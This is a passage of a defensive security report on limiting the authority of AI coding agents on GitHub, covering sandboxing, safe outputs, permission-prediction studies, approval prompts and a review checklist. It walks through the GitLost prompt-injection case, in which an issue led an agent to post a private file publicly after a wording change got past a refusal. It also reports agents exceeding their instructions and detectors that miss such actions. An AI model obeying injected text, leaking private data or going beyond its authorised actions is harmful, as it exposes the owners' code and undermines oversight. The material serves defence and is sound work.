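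Nobody has shown that the method works on real systems. The paper's only example is an invented company with ten agents, and Parisel leaves the choice of thresholds and the accuracy of the results to future work. The results depend heavily on those thresholds. Three of the example's four arrows have an influence potential exactly equal to the threshold θ, so raising θ slightly would remove both collusion findings. The model also leaves out time, the state of a workflow and the difference between reading a resource and deleting it.

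The threshold could hide a serious link like the one in Clinejection. Suppose Cline had treated its nightly job as an agent and put the cache and publishing credentials in the same part of the tree, at the depth of the queues in Parisel's example. The influence potential between the triage agent and the nightly job would then be at most 2 × 2^−7, or about 0.016, which is too low to produce an arrow at the example's threshold. For the graph to show the link, Cline would have needed a much lower threshold or a tree that placed its publishing credentials in a different division.

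A closure without a threshold would include this link, along with many harmless ones that someone has to check by hand. That is probably manageable for a single repository. A team can also use the gatekeeping argument without the numbers, by listing every agent that can approve something and finding out who can write what each agent reads before it decides.

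## Keeping secrets, network access and write access away from the agent

A team can reduce an agent's effective authority by granting it less access. GitHub built Agentic Workflows so that the agent holds no secrets, contacts only approved websites and can't write to GitHub directly. In July 2026, the security company Noma showed that an agent on this system could still publish the contents of a private repository, using only the access its owners had given it.

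### One run, from trigger to finished work

Suppose a company keeps a calendar component in a public repository called `calendar`. When someone opens an issue there, an agent checks whether the report includes a version number and steps to reproduce the bug, and posts a comment asking for anything missing. A stranger reports that the date field shows the wrong month. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages this run would have gone through in May 2026. To see what each stage protects, assume that an attacker controls the agent completely and can run any code inside its environment.

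The maintainers write the workflow in plain English, with settings at the top for its trigger, permissions, websites and outputs. A compiler turns this file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow. It rejects invalid settings and ties each outside action to one exact version of its code, so nobody can swap in a different version later. In strict mode, which is the default, it also rejects write permissions for the agent and wildcards in the list of websites. Compilation happens before the agent runs, so an attacker who later takes control of the agent can't affect this stage. But the compiler can't determine whether an agent with access to ten repositories needs all ten.

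When the stranger opens the issue, one job checks whether that person may start the workflow. These maintainers have opened the workflow to everyone and lowered the integrity filter, because most reports come from people they don't know. A second job cleans the issue's text by replacing links to unapproved sites with "(redacted)", stopping mentions from notifying people and cutting text that exceeds 0.5 MB or 65,000 lines. This job leaves an injection in ordinary English unchanged, and because it turns HTML tags into plain text, the agent can still read a hidden comment that Copilot's filter would have removed.

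The agent then starts in a container, an environment separated from the rest of the machine. A firewall sends its web traffic through a proxy, which allows connections only to approved domains. The set-up program gives up its permission to change the firewall's rules before it launches the agent. A compromised agent could still run programs, damage its own copy of the code and send data to any approved domain. Sending data to an approved domain is a risk if outsiders can read or publish content there, as they could on the website that Claude Code had approved in advance. GitHub also excludes covert channels from its threat model, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that the firewall blocks them.

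The agent needs a credential to use its language model. GitHub keeps that credential in a separate container, the API proxy, which forwards the agent's model requests. A compromised agent can't copy the credential, but it can use it for the rest of the run, because the proxy doesn't check which program in the agent's container sent a request. An attacker could have the model do other work at the organisation's expense. According to GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026), teams can now use the built-in GITHUB_TOKEN and have the organisation billed directly, so they don't have to store a long-lived personal token for this purpose.

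Another container, the MCP gateway, holds the credentials for the agent's tools. It starts each MCP server in its own container and blocks any tool that the maintainers haven't listed. The agent reads GitHub through a read-only server. An attacker who compromised the agent could call the listed tools with any inputs, and so could read everything the server's token gives access to. That is all public if the token covers only `calendar`, but if it covers the whole organisation, the attacker can also read the private code without seeing the token.

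These protections depend on the firewall, the gateway and the machine's operating system working correctly. GitHub trusts these components, and a flaw in one of them could let an attacker escape the container.

### Safe outputs and the single comment

The agent can't post its comment. It uses safe outputs, GitHub's mechanism by which an agent only requests changes and a separate job checks and applies them. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* gives these settings for a workflow that may add one comment:

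```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read

safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
    max: 1
```

The first block sets the agent's own permissions, and the second allows it to request one comment per run. The job that posts the comment receives `issues: write`, but it starts only after the agent has finished, and the agent never has access to its token. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) expresses this separation with sets. If *P*(*a*) is the set of permissions of the agent's job and *W* is the set of all write permissions, then:

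*P*(*a*) ∩ *W* = ∅

The agent must also be unable to reach any credential that belongs to a job with write access at any point during the run.

Each request goes into a file, which GitHub Actions stores and passes to later jobs. The program that records requests runs in the same environment as the agent, so a reviewer should assume a compromised agent could tamper with the file. A later job checks the requests again, outside the agent's reach. The table shows what an attacker could achieve with the settings above.

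| What the compromised agent requests | What happens |
|---|---|
| Five comments | At most one appears |
| A label, or a change to the code | The job refuses, because the settings don't allow it |
| A comment in another repository | The job refuses, because the settings don't name another repository |
| A comment with a link to an unapproved site | The job removes the link |
| A comment with false advice | The comment appears, unless threat detection stops it |
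| A comment that quotes a private file the agent has read | The comment appears, unless threat detection stops it |

The limit applies to each run, so someone who opens a hundred issues could still trigger a hundred comments. GitHub acknowledges that an agent may use considerable resources within its limits and recommends monitoring.

Authors can also loosen the settings a great deal. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* describes a wildcard that lets the agent choose the target repository during the run. The writing job's credential then determines where the agent's text can go, so a reviewer has to examine that credential as well as the agent's.

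A compromised agent may also influence later runs. Agentic Workflows can save an agent's notes in a cache, and a false note there could mislead the next agent. The specification divides this cache by integrity level, so a run at the `approved` level doesn't read notes from a run that accepted text from anyone. Runs at the same level still share notes.

### Fixed rules and AI-based threat detection

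Most of these checks are deterministic, so the same request always gets the same answer. The agent can't get past the one-comment limit by arguing persuasively for a second comment. But a fixed rule catches only what its author anticipated. For instance, before GitHub stores the agent's files, a program searches them for the exact values of the workflow's secrets and masks all but the first three characters. It would miss a secret written backwards, and it would also miss private source code, which isn't on its list of secrets.

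The AI-based check looks for problems that are hard to put into a rule. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that a second model, in a job without write permissions, reads the requested outputs, any code changes and the workflow's instructions. It reports any prompt injection, leaked secret or malicious code it finds. If it finds any of these, or if the detection job itself breaks down, the workflow fails and nothing reaches GitHub.

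Detection is weak when the detector is confident but wrong. By default, the detector uses the same AI engine as the agent, so both may misread the same text in the same way. The detector also reads what the agent wrote, which an attacker may have shaped to look harmless. Authors can choose a different engine and add conventional scanners. They can also turn detection off, which GitHub suggests doing temporarily if detection keeps failing. A reviewer should check that it is back on.

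Threat detection lowers the chance that a harmful comment appears, but GitHub gives no figure for how often it succeeds. A team deciding what to let an agent read should therefore assume that detection will sometimes fail.

### Copilot cloud agent and agents on workstations

Copilot cloud agent also has a firewall that limits its internet access, but GitHub documents that it doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that prepare the agent's environment. A setup step that installs a tampered library could send data anywhere before the agent has read the issue. An MCP server could do the same with whatever the agent passes to it. Agentic Workflows routes connections to MCP servers through the gateway, and servers in containers can have their own lists of approved domains.

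| | Agentic Workflows | Copilot cloud agent | Agent on a developer's workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub credential | Read-only, in the gateway | A token that GitHub revokes after the session | Often the developer's login or token |
| Network access | Approved domains | A firewall with gaps for MCP servers and setup steps | Usually whatever the developer can reach |
| Changes on GitHub | A separate job applies them | The agent pushes to one branch | The agent makes them directly |

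On a workstation, the developer has to build this protection herself. Haulos says developers usually put a GitHub token in the agent's environment and tell the agent to use GitHub's command-line program. A careful developer might create a short-lived token with a narrow scope and run the agent in a sandbox or on a separate virtual machine. Haulos warns that even this leaves problems. If the token is inside the sandbox, a compromised agent can read it and send it out over any connection the sandbox allows.

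Without a sandbox, the agent can usually open whatever the developer's programs can, including her saved credentials and code from unrelated projects. GitHub has begun to offer sandboxes for Copilot's tools, both on the user's machine and in the cloud, according to the news listing on its *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* page. A reviewer should ask which files, credentials and domains a sandbox leaves available, because a sandbox that contains the developer's token and can reach GitHub doesn't stop the agent from using her rights there.

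### GitLost

For an attack they called GitLost, Noma's researchers set up an agentic workflow in a public repository. When someone assigned an issue, the workflow read the issue's title and body and replied in a comment. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the agent could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

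The researchers opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a colleague in sales. It asked ordinary questions and also requested the contents of a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public reply. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused this request when it stood alone, but complied when a small wording change made it look like part of the existing task.

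Noma used its own repositories, and the leaked file was a short description of a test project. The experiment shows that the route works, but there is no report of an attacker using it on a real organisation. Noma says an attacker only had to open an issue and wait, but the attack also requires a person or an automation to assign the issue. In the test, the researchers assigned it themselves.

MCP Directory's *GitLost* examines the workflow's files, which Noma left public. They show how little the other protections mattered:

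- The agent's access to GitHub was read-only, and the attack needed only reading.
- The settings allowed a single comment, and the agent requested a single comment.
- The firewall controlled the agent's own connections, but the file left in a comment that GitHub's separate job posted.
- The rule for outgoing requests accepted any content.
- Threat detection was running, according to MCP Directory, but it didn't stop the comment.

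Accounts differ on which safeguard the change in wording defeated. Expert Insights describes the agent's model refusing and then complying, while MCP Directory attributes the failure to the threat detection job. Both safeguards rely on a model's judgement, so how far to trust them doesn't depend on which account is right.

It is less clear how the issue got past integrity filtering, which by default hides strangers' content from agents in public repositories. The workflow took its minimum integrity level from a variable, so the workflow file doesn't show which level applied. The issue would also have passed if it came from an account that GitHub counted as the repository's owner. A team can test its own workflow by opening a harmless issue from an account with no connection to the organisation.

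### Design flaw or misconfiguration?

Noma considers GitLost a design flaw. According to InfoQ, Noma argues that code enforces the boundaries in older systems, whereas the agent's own behaviour partly enforces them in this one. A model that follows instructions will sometimes follow the wrong ones. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* likewise calls it a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product.

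Several developers disagreed in comments that MCP Directory collected. The workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository, so the researchers had to create a broader token and give it to the workflow to reach the private one. One commenter compared this to running a build job with access to secrets on code that strangers submit, which nobody would blame on GitHub. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* supports part of this objection. It states that a workflow needs explicit authentication to read any other repository, and that GitHub prefers apps to personal tokens for this because apps allow finer control.

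MCP Directory replies that every proof of concept has to create the conditions it tests, and that the important question is how many organisations have created those conditions by accident. It says quite a few probably have, because using one token for everything is convenient, but it gives no count.

The objectors are right about the cause, since a token limited to the public repository would have left the agent with nothing private to leak. Noma better explains what happened next. GitHub's system let the agent read from a private repository and write to a public one, and relied only on a model's judgement to keep private information out of public comments. A fixed rule could have blocked the comment based on where its information came from. GitHub had announced plans in March for controls based on whether repositories are public or private, and its gateway already tracks secrecy tags but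 doesn't enforce them. GitHub could therefore improve the design, but customers can narrow their tokens without waiting for it to do so.

Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing it. Soon afterwards, The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not released a code fix, added a warning Noma had proposed for its documentation, or answered questions from The Register. Kiteworks, which sells data security products, later wrote in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* that GitHub had updated its documentation, but didn't say what had changed. It also wrote that Noma considered the flaw still open. A team should therefore assume that the combination in Noma's test still works and remove it from its own workflows.

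### The rule against combining three abilities

GitLost needed text from an outsider, access to private data and a way to publish. A reviewer can turn this into a rule: if an agent reads untrusted text, it should not be able, in the same run, to both read private data and send information to people who aren't allowed to see that data.

The idea predates GitLost by more than a year. In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used an issue in a public repository to make an agent reveal private information through GitHub's MCP server. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer Simon Willison called the three abilities behind that attack a "lethal trifecta". A commenter discussing the attack on the forum Hacker News proposed that an agent should have at most two of the three in a session.

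Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, sets a similar limit. An agent should be able to do no more than two of these things in one session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. If a task requires all three, Meta calls for supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

The two versions differ mainly in the third ability. Willison is concerned with leaks, so he counts only ways of sending data out. Meta also counts changes, such as deleting a branch, even if they leak no data. An agent that reads strangers' issues, holds production credentials and can damage a live system, but cannot send data out, is therefore covered by Meta's version but not by Willison's trifecta.

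Neither version makes every pair of abilities safe. A reviewer who counted only the declared permissions of Cline's triage agent might have found two abilities and perhaps a minor third, yet the shared cache gave a path to the credentials for publishing Cline. Reviewers should therefore count abilities by the agent's effective authority, which includes what other jobs do with its files.

The rule also offers little protection against mistakes. An agent that reads only trusted text can still paste a private file into a public comment because it misunderstood its task. A person should check the output of any agent that can read private data and post publicly, even if no outsider can steer the agent.

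To repair a workflow like Noma's, a team has to remove one of the three abilities:

| What the team removes | How | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Limit the token to the current repository | Context from other projects |
| Untrusted text | Hide issues until a maintainer has approved them | The ability to answer strangers promptly |
| The outward channel | Hold each comment until a person approves it | The ability to reply unattended |

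For an agent that replies to strangers, limiting the token is usually the least disruptive fix, because the agent can still do most of its job. Splitting the work between two agents helps only if little can pass between them. If one agent reads strangers' issues and sends a free-text summary to a second agent with private access, the summary can carry a prompt injection. Restricting the first agent to a fixed list of labels, such as "bug" or "question", leaves much less room for an injection.

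Some useful workflows need to cross repositories. The team behind Aspire, a set of tools for building distributed applications, has an agent that proposes documentation for product changes (GitHub, 2026). The agent starts from merged changes, and subject-matter experts review its pull requests. To misuse it, an outsider would have to get a harmful change merged and then get the resulting pull request past a second group of reviewers.

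### What isolation costs

GitHub concedes that keeping all secrets from an agent involves "a fundamental trade-off between security and utility". A coding agent needs compilers, scripts and the project's files to build and test its work. Installing them all in a sealed container would repeat setup that GitHub Actions has already done and require approving more websites for downloads.

As a compromise, GitHub lets the agent read much of the host machine's file system but hides selected folders. The agent can then use the programs already installed there. It can also write to the home and temporary folders, because many coding agents break without broad access to their machine. The team therefore depends on GitHub having hidden every folder that might contain a credential. A team that runs its own machines should check what else it has stored on them.

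Delaying writes until the agent has finished also makes some tasks awkward. If an agent needs to open two issues and mention the first in the second, it can't know the first issue's number because that issue doesn't exist yet. GitHub solves this with temporary identifiers, which the writing job later replaces with real numbers. But an agent that needs to see how people or other systems respond to a pull request still has to wait for another run.

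GitHub's specification rejects the simplest alternatives, which are to bar agents from requesting changes or to have a person approve every change. The first would limit agents to giving advice, and the second would lose much of the time saved to waiting for approval. A team can still require approval for the few outputs that need it. For example, the agent in `calendar` could post requests for a version number unattended and leave any question about the company's private code to an engineer.

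## Narrowing permissions to the task

An administrator approves a GitHub App's permissions at installation, but a coding agent's needs change from task to task. It may need write access to code to repair the date field in `calendar`. If its next task is only to summarise the open issues, that write access is an unnecessary risk. A team could request a narrower installation token for each task, but someone or something must still work out what each task needs, and GitHub's permissions are too coarse to express some useful limits.

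### Five levels of permission in one bug fix

Suppose Ana assigns the date-field issue to an agent. Her team can limit the agent's access at five levels.

| Level | Limit for this repair | What the limit prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The agent has tools only for reading and editing code, running tests and saving a branch | Publishing a release |
| Individual calls | The runtime checks each request, and refuses to save the branch until the tests have run | Saving untested code |
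| Arguments | The saving tool accepts only the repository `calendar` and the branch `fix-date-field` | Overwriting a colleague's branch |
| Returned data | The issue tool removes the reporter's email address | Copying the address into the pull request |
| Sub-agents | A helper that writes a test can read code and run tests, but not save a branch | Gaining write access through the helper |

GitHub's permissions alone can't set the limit on arguments in this example, because write access to `contents` isn't specific to one branch. The runtime has to check the branch name. This check is easy when a tool takes the repository and branch as separate inputs, but much harder when the agent can run any command, since a single command can read files, change them and send them elsewhere. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves actions in place of the user, therefore ignores standing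 rules such as one that allows any Python script to run.

Sub-agents need a separate check because the main agent's instruction appears where a user's normally would. As Anthropic points out, this makes any task look authorised. Auto mode checks the task when the main agent hands it over, and can block it then. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results come back, but this review only adds a warning.

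Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should decide whether to authorise each tool call when it happens, rather than rely on a broad credential granted at the start. In their review, they also list enforcement during the run among the main unsolved problems. Other researchers try to make most of these decisions before the run begins.

### Predicting permissions from the task's description

In September 2026, Noyan evaluated a system that grants an agent a permission only if three sources allow it:

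- **Role:** each department has a fixed ceiling, the set of permissions that its agents may ever hold.
- **Task text:** a classifier reads the task's description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
- **Policy:** rules drawn from the company's written policy forbid risky pairs, such as reading the database and making web requests, except in departments whose work requires both.

The dataset consists of 600 task descriptions that a language model wrote for an invented company with six departments. Each description is labeled with the minimum permissions the task needs, out of 15, and an independent expert's labels matched these almost perfectly. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, and an agent with all 15 scores 31. He trained the classifier on 500 descriptions and tested it on the other 100.

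The classifier is a version of RoBERTa-large, a small language model that can run on a company's own machines. Noyan compared it with a simple word-counting program and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model that he gave six examples.

| Classifier | Tasks given an unneeded permission | Tasks denied a needed permission | Average unneeded permissions, weighted by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
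| Word counts | 33% | 43% | 0.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 1.12 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.63 |

Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large for security because an unneeded permission could help an attacker, while a missing one only stops the task. He made the model stricter about risky permissions for the rest of the evaluation, which lowered the average excess to 0.53.

He then measured how much of the full score of 31 each part of the system removed. The role ceiling alone removed 27.9%, the classifier alone 84.2%, and the two together 84.4%. Adding the policy rules made no difference. In this company, limits based on the task removed about three times as much access as limits based on the department.

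This measure counts every removal, including wrong ones, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The ceiling's extra 0.2 points came from two tasks where it removed a permission the task needed. Still, the classifier seems to have removed most of the excess, since it left agents with an average score of 4.89, of which only 0.53 was unneeded.

The drawback was that the assembled system denied 23% of tasks a permission they needed. If the date-field repair were one of them, the agent would have to ask for more access or give up. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that practical use would require fewer than 10% of tasks to be denied a needed permission and a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that roughly nine in ten granted permissions were necessary. No configuration met both conditions. Handling external email with a fixed allowlist raised precision to 0.940 but still left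 18% of tasks without a permission they needed.

The policy rules had no effect when used with this classifier because it never granted a forbidden pair. Without the classifier, they reduced the permission ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Almost none of the blocked tasks would have used both permissions in the pair, but the rules applied because the department's ceiling contained both. Noyan recommends applying the rules during the run, when the agent tries to use the second permission, but has not tested this.

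He acknowledges other limits. The data are synthetic, the test set is small, and he derived the policy rules himself. The same six departments appear in training and testing, so the classifier may have memorised their habits. Some permissions are too coarse. Permission to read the database, for example, covers both harmless and sensitive records. All 600 descriptions are legitimate, so the results don't show how the system performs when someone writes a description to deceive it.

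### Whether the result holds for more capable agents

Noyan expects his results to hold as agents become more capable, because an agent can't use a credential that isn't there, however well it reasons. He adds that the classifier doesn't have to improve as the agent does, since it reads the user's task and doesn't evaluate the agent's work.

The argument is sound for a credential the agent cannot get any other way. But the experiments did not run an agent, so they provide no evidence about how capability affects the outcome. A more capable agent could do more harm with the permissions it keeps. It might find a credential that someone left in a file, or alter files that a job with wider access uses, as in the Cline case.

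People may also give more capable agents longer and vaguer tasks. "Repair the date field" suggests a short list of permissions, but "make the calendar easier to use" could require almost anything, and the agent may not discover what it needs until halfway through. Noyan concedes that his design does not solve the problem of tasks whose scope expands over several steps. The 84.4% figure therefore applies to short, clear office tasks, and longer ones could lead to more wrong denials, broader grants or both.

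### Changing the rules during a run

A system that can adjust permissions as the work proceeds suits such tasks better. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may take, and an ordinary program blocks any call that no rule allows.

In Progent, a language model writes the first rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program, an SMT solver, then uses logic to check whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones don't. Any change that would allow a new call needs approval, and Progent applies the rest automatically.

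For the date-field repair, the first rules might let the agent read the issue and edit any file in `calendar`. Once the agent finds the fault, the model that writes the rules could propose limiting edits to that file, and Progent would apply the change at once. The solver holds any expansion for approval, so if an injected comment led the model to propose access to `billing`, the agent wouldn't gain it unnoticed.

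Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks of attacks on agents. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as useful as before. On AgentDojo, only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

These benchmarks measure resistance to attack, so they show little about an agent's own mistakes. Progent also can't stop harm that the rules allow. An agent with permission to edit the date-field file could add a security flaw to it. The result depends on how the team handles proposed expansions of the agent's permissions. A team can have Progent refuse them all, send them to a person or accept them all, but accepting them all gives up the protection against growing permissions.

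An approval can also go out of date. If Ana approves a change and a test then reveals a problem, the approved action may still be waiting to run. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority and rejecting actions approved under an older number. Shajari has tested this only in a simulated trading system.

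### Elastic least privilege

Progent's rules limit which tools the agent can use but don't encourage it to choose the least powerful of them. Elastic least privilege, proposed by Parkinson and colleagues in October 2026, is meant to do both. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more, up to a maximum set by its owner. Each borrowed permission expires, and every minute the agent holds it uses up part of a budget that refills slowly. The agent sees how much of the budget each option would use before choosing, and can return a permission early to use less. Some combinations of permissions are forbidden regardless of the budget.

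The cost per minute is:

*ρ* = *s* × Σ *hᵢwᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the power of each borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *hᵢ* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. If the owner adopts Meta's Agents Rule of Two, *s* is 1.5 when the session has one of the rule's three properties and 3 when it has two. The system refuses to grant the third. A session keeps these properties after a permission expires, because the agent may retain what it read.

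In the paper's example, an agent with access to public issues must fix a failed build in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to the repository adds a second property, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, or about 14 with the surcharge for a second request. The agent reads for six minutes, writes for six and returns both permissions, which uses 93 units in total. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

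The paper also describes a hypothetical attack in which an injected instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, but the system blocks it from opening a public pull request. The ban on combining these permissions prevents the leak, while the budget only limits how much private code the agent can read. A budget alone would protect secrets poorly, because an agent can leak them in seconds.

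These numbers come from a simulation. Parkinson and colleagues chose its settings to illustrate the idea and say it is not an empirical result; the paper reports no experiments. A GitHub App's installation tokens could already provide part of the design, but they last an hour. Lending permissions for less time would require revoking the tokens early or running a program between the agent and GitHub.

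An overlapping team has since tested one part of the idea, whether agents choose less powerful tools when they can see how powerful each one is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran eight models on 544 simulated tasks from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), the study in which many agents chose overprivileged tools. Each task offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete it. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works.

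The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most.

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Each tool's privilege and cost | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to prefer least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
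| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Early use of powerful tools fell by half when the model was shown the costs, but mostly because it tried every ordinary tool once before using a powerful one anyway. The instruction, which also told the model to retry failed tools, reduced early use more, and combining the two reduced it most. Irrelevant information in the same format, such as response times, did not reduce early use in any of the eight models.

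Models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it often stopped after the errors and finished only about 20% of tasks with nothing extra. Five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of tasks without a powerful tool, even under their best condition. The costs in this experiment separated ordinary from powerful tools perfectly, which real labels might not do. The experiment did not enforce a budget, so it supports showing agents the cost of their tools but does not test most of the elastic design.

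### Asking a person before each action

A team could avoid predicting permissions by having a person approve every action. The usual evidence against this is that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Parkinson and colleagues attribute the figure to "one vendor", which is Anthropic. The company reported it for Claude Code users in its March 2026 post on auto mode, without saying how many users or prompts it counted, or over what period.

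The 93% approval rate shows that prompts rarely stop an action, but not whether people read them. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 93%, but a user who refused 7% at random could reach the same rate. To measure attention, you would need to know which requests were dangerous and count how often users refused them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later test of this kind, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total to just under 90%.

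This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but Anthropic published it to support making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than an engineer working on her own project, so they may have been less careful. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would explain some of the decline.

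According to the same article, users approve 97% of prompts in everyday use. By contrast, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. This suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a single command, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the design and not because it is unsafe. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, so asking about everything can lead people to grant more access than they would have for a single task.

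A classifier makes mistakes too. In the March post, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In these cases it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For instance, asking an agent to clean up a pull request does not clearly authorise it to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

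Teams can make better use of people's attention by asking them only when an agent needs to exceed its task's permissions. Progent's 6% suggests that such requests could be rare. Even early in a session, though, the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands, so the prompt also has to make the problem easy to see. Parkinson and colleagues propose combining related requests and describing them from the system's own records, because an injected instruction may control the agent's explanation. In their example, the owner sees one request for access to 22 private repositories during a task to summarise public issues.

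### When an outsider writes the task

If a task's text determines the agent's permissions, whoever writes the text can influence them. The stranger who reported the wrong month could add that the fix requires changing the release workflow. A classifier might then grant the agent access to that workflow before it starts. Noyan concedes that his classifier would grant too much if an attacker had altered the description.

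His main defence is that the classifier can only choose from permissions within the role ceiling. At worst, a deceptive task gets every permission the ceiling allows, which the agent would have had without the classifier. The defence holds only if the team keeps the ceiling as low as it would without a classifier. If engineers add permissions to the ceiling because they trust the classifier to withhold them, a deceptive issue could give an attacker more access than an ordinary GitHub App would have had.

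Setting permissions before the agent reads any comments or files also helps, because text it reads later can't change them. Progent allows later changes but requires approval to expand permissions. Neither approach protects the initial choice of permissions when the issue itself is the task.

A team could instead base the permissions only on what Ana writes, but if she writes just "fix this issue", the classifier has little information unless it also reads the stranger's report. In a public repository, it is safer for Ana to choose a type of task, such as "bug fix", that has a fixed set of permissions. Some repairs would then get slightly more access than they need, and an unusual one might have to wait for an engineer to grant more. The report could not give the agent access to the release workflow, but the stranger could still influence the code that the agent writes, so someone has to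 review the pull request.

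## The review checklist, applied to two agents

Permissions chosen for a type of task limit a single run. Before the first run, a team has to decide whether the agent should work in the repository and who is responsible for it. The checklist below extends GitHub's App review to the questions that coding agents raise. No organisation has endorsed this synthesis as a standard, and nobody has measured whether it prevents incidents.

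In the last column, "ordinary" marks a question an administrator would already ask before installing a GitHub App. "Tightened" marks a stricter version of such a question, and "new" marks one that isn't part of the ordinary review.

| Item | Question | Evidence to demand | Answer that stops approval | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and owner | What job does the agent do, and who answers for it? | A one-sentence job description, a named employee and a deputy | "It helps the team", or an owner who has left | Tightened |
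| 2. Identity and credential | Whose name do its actions carry, and when does its credential expire? | A test action in GitHub's records; the credential's type, scope and expiry | It borrows a person's login or shares an account with another program | Ordinary |
| 3. Who can start it | Which people and events start a run? | A list of triggers, and a test of each from an outside account | Someone can start it whom the team wouldn't trust with its permissions | New |
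| 4. Text it reads | Who can write text that reaches the model? | A list of sources and their authors, including rules files and tool descriptions | "Only our own repository", with no list of who writes there | New |
| 5. Tools and declared permissions | Does the job need each of them? | The tool list and the actual token's permissions, each matched to a task | A tool or permission that no task needs | Ordinary for permissions, new for tools |
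| 6. Effective authority | Who or what acts on its output, and with which rights? | A map of consumers, extended until no new ones appear | The map reaches production or a publishing credential without a check on the way | New |
| 7. Secrets and environment | What could hostile code read where the agent runs? | A list of readable files and settings, made from inside that environment | It can read a credential | New |
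| 8. Outputs and egress | Where can its text and data go, and who can read them there? | A list of channels and domains, and a test request that the firewall blocks | It reads strangers' text and private data, and can publish | New |
| 9. Approvals and irreversible actions | What can't the team undo, and who approves it? | A test in which the requester tries to approve the agent's work | One person can request, approve and complete such an action | Tightened |
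| 10. Logs | Can an investigator get from a change to the run, the requester and the text behind it? | One such trace, made by someone who didn't build the agent | The trail ends at a shared name, or the agent can edit the log | Tightened |
| 11. Revocation | How quickly can the team stop the agent, and does the old credential then fail? | The record of a drill | Nobody has tried | Tightened |
| 12. Reopening | Which changes end the approval? | A list of events, a person who watches for them and an expiry date | The approval has no end | Tightened |

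A single stopping answer blocks approval until the team changes the configuration, and "we don't know" counts as a stopping answer. The checklist has no overall score because excellent logs can't make up for an exposed publishing token.

The evidence has to show what the system enforces. The threat model for Apache Magpie (2026), a framework for running agents on open-source maintainers' own computers, distinguishes enforced limits from conventions. Magpie gives agents written procedures called skills, and Magpie's maintainers describe the rule that each skill should stay within its own task as a convention, because no program enforces it. They also label each claim in the threat model as documented, confirmed by a maintainer, assumed or inferred. Under their current policy, they can't close a vulnerability report on the basis of an assumed or inferred claim. A permission reviewer can adopt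 the same rule. If a settings page suggests that outsiders can't start an agent, that remains an inference until someone tries it from an outside account.

### A triage agent in a public repository

Suppose a company wants an agent to sort new issues in its public repository `calendar`. An engineer builds one with GitHub Agentic Workflows and then leaves the company. The agent labels each issue, comments on it and looks for duplicates in the company's other projects.

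| Item | First configuration | Result | After the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and owner | "Helps with issues"; its owner has left | Stop | Chooses labels for new issues; Ana owns it and Ben is her deputy |
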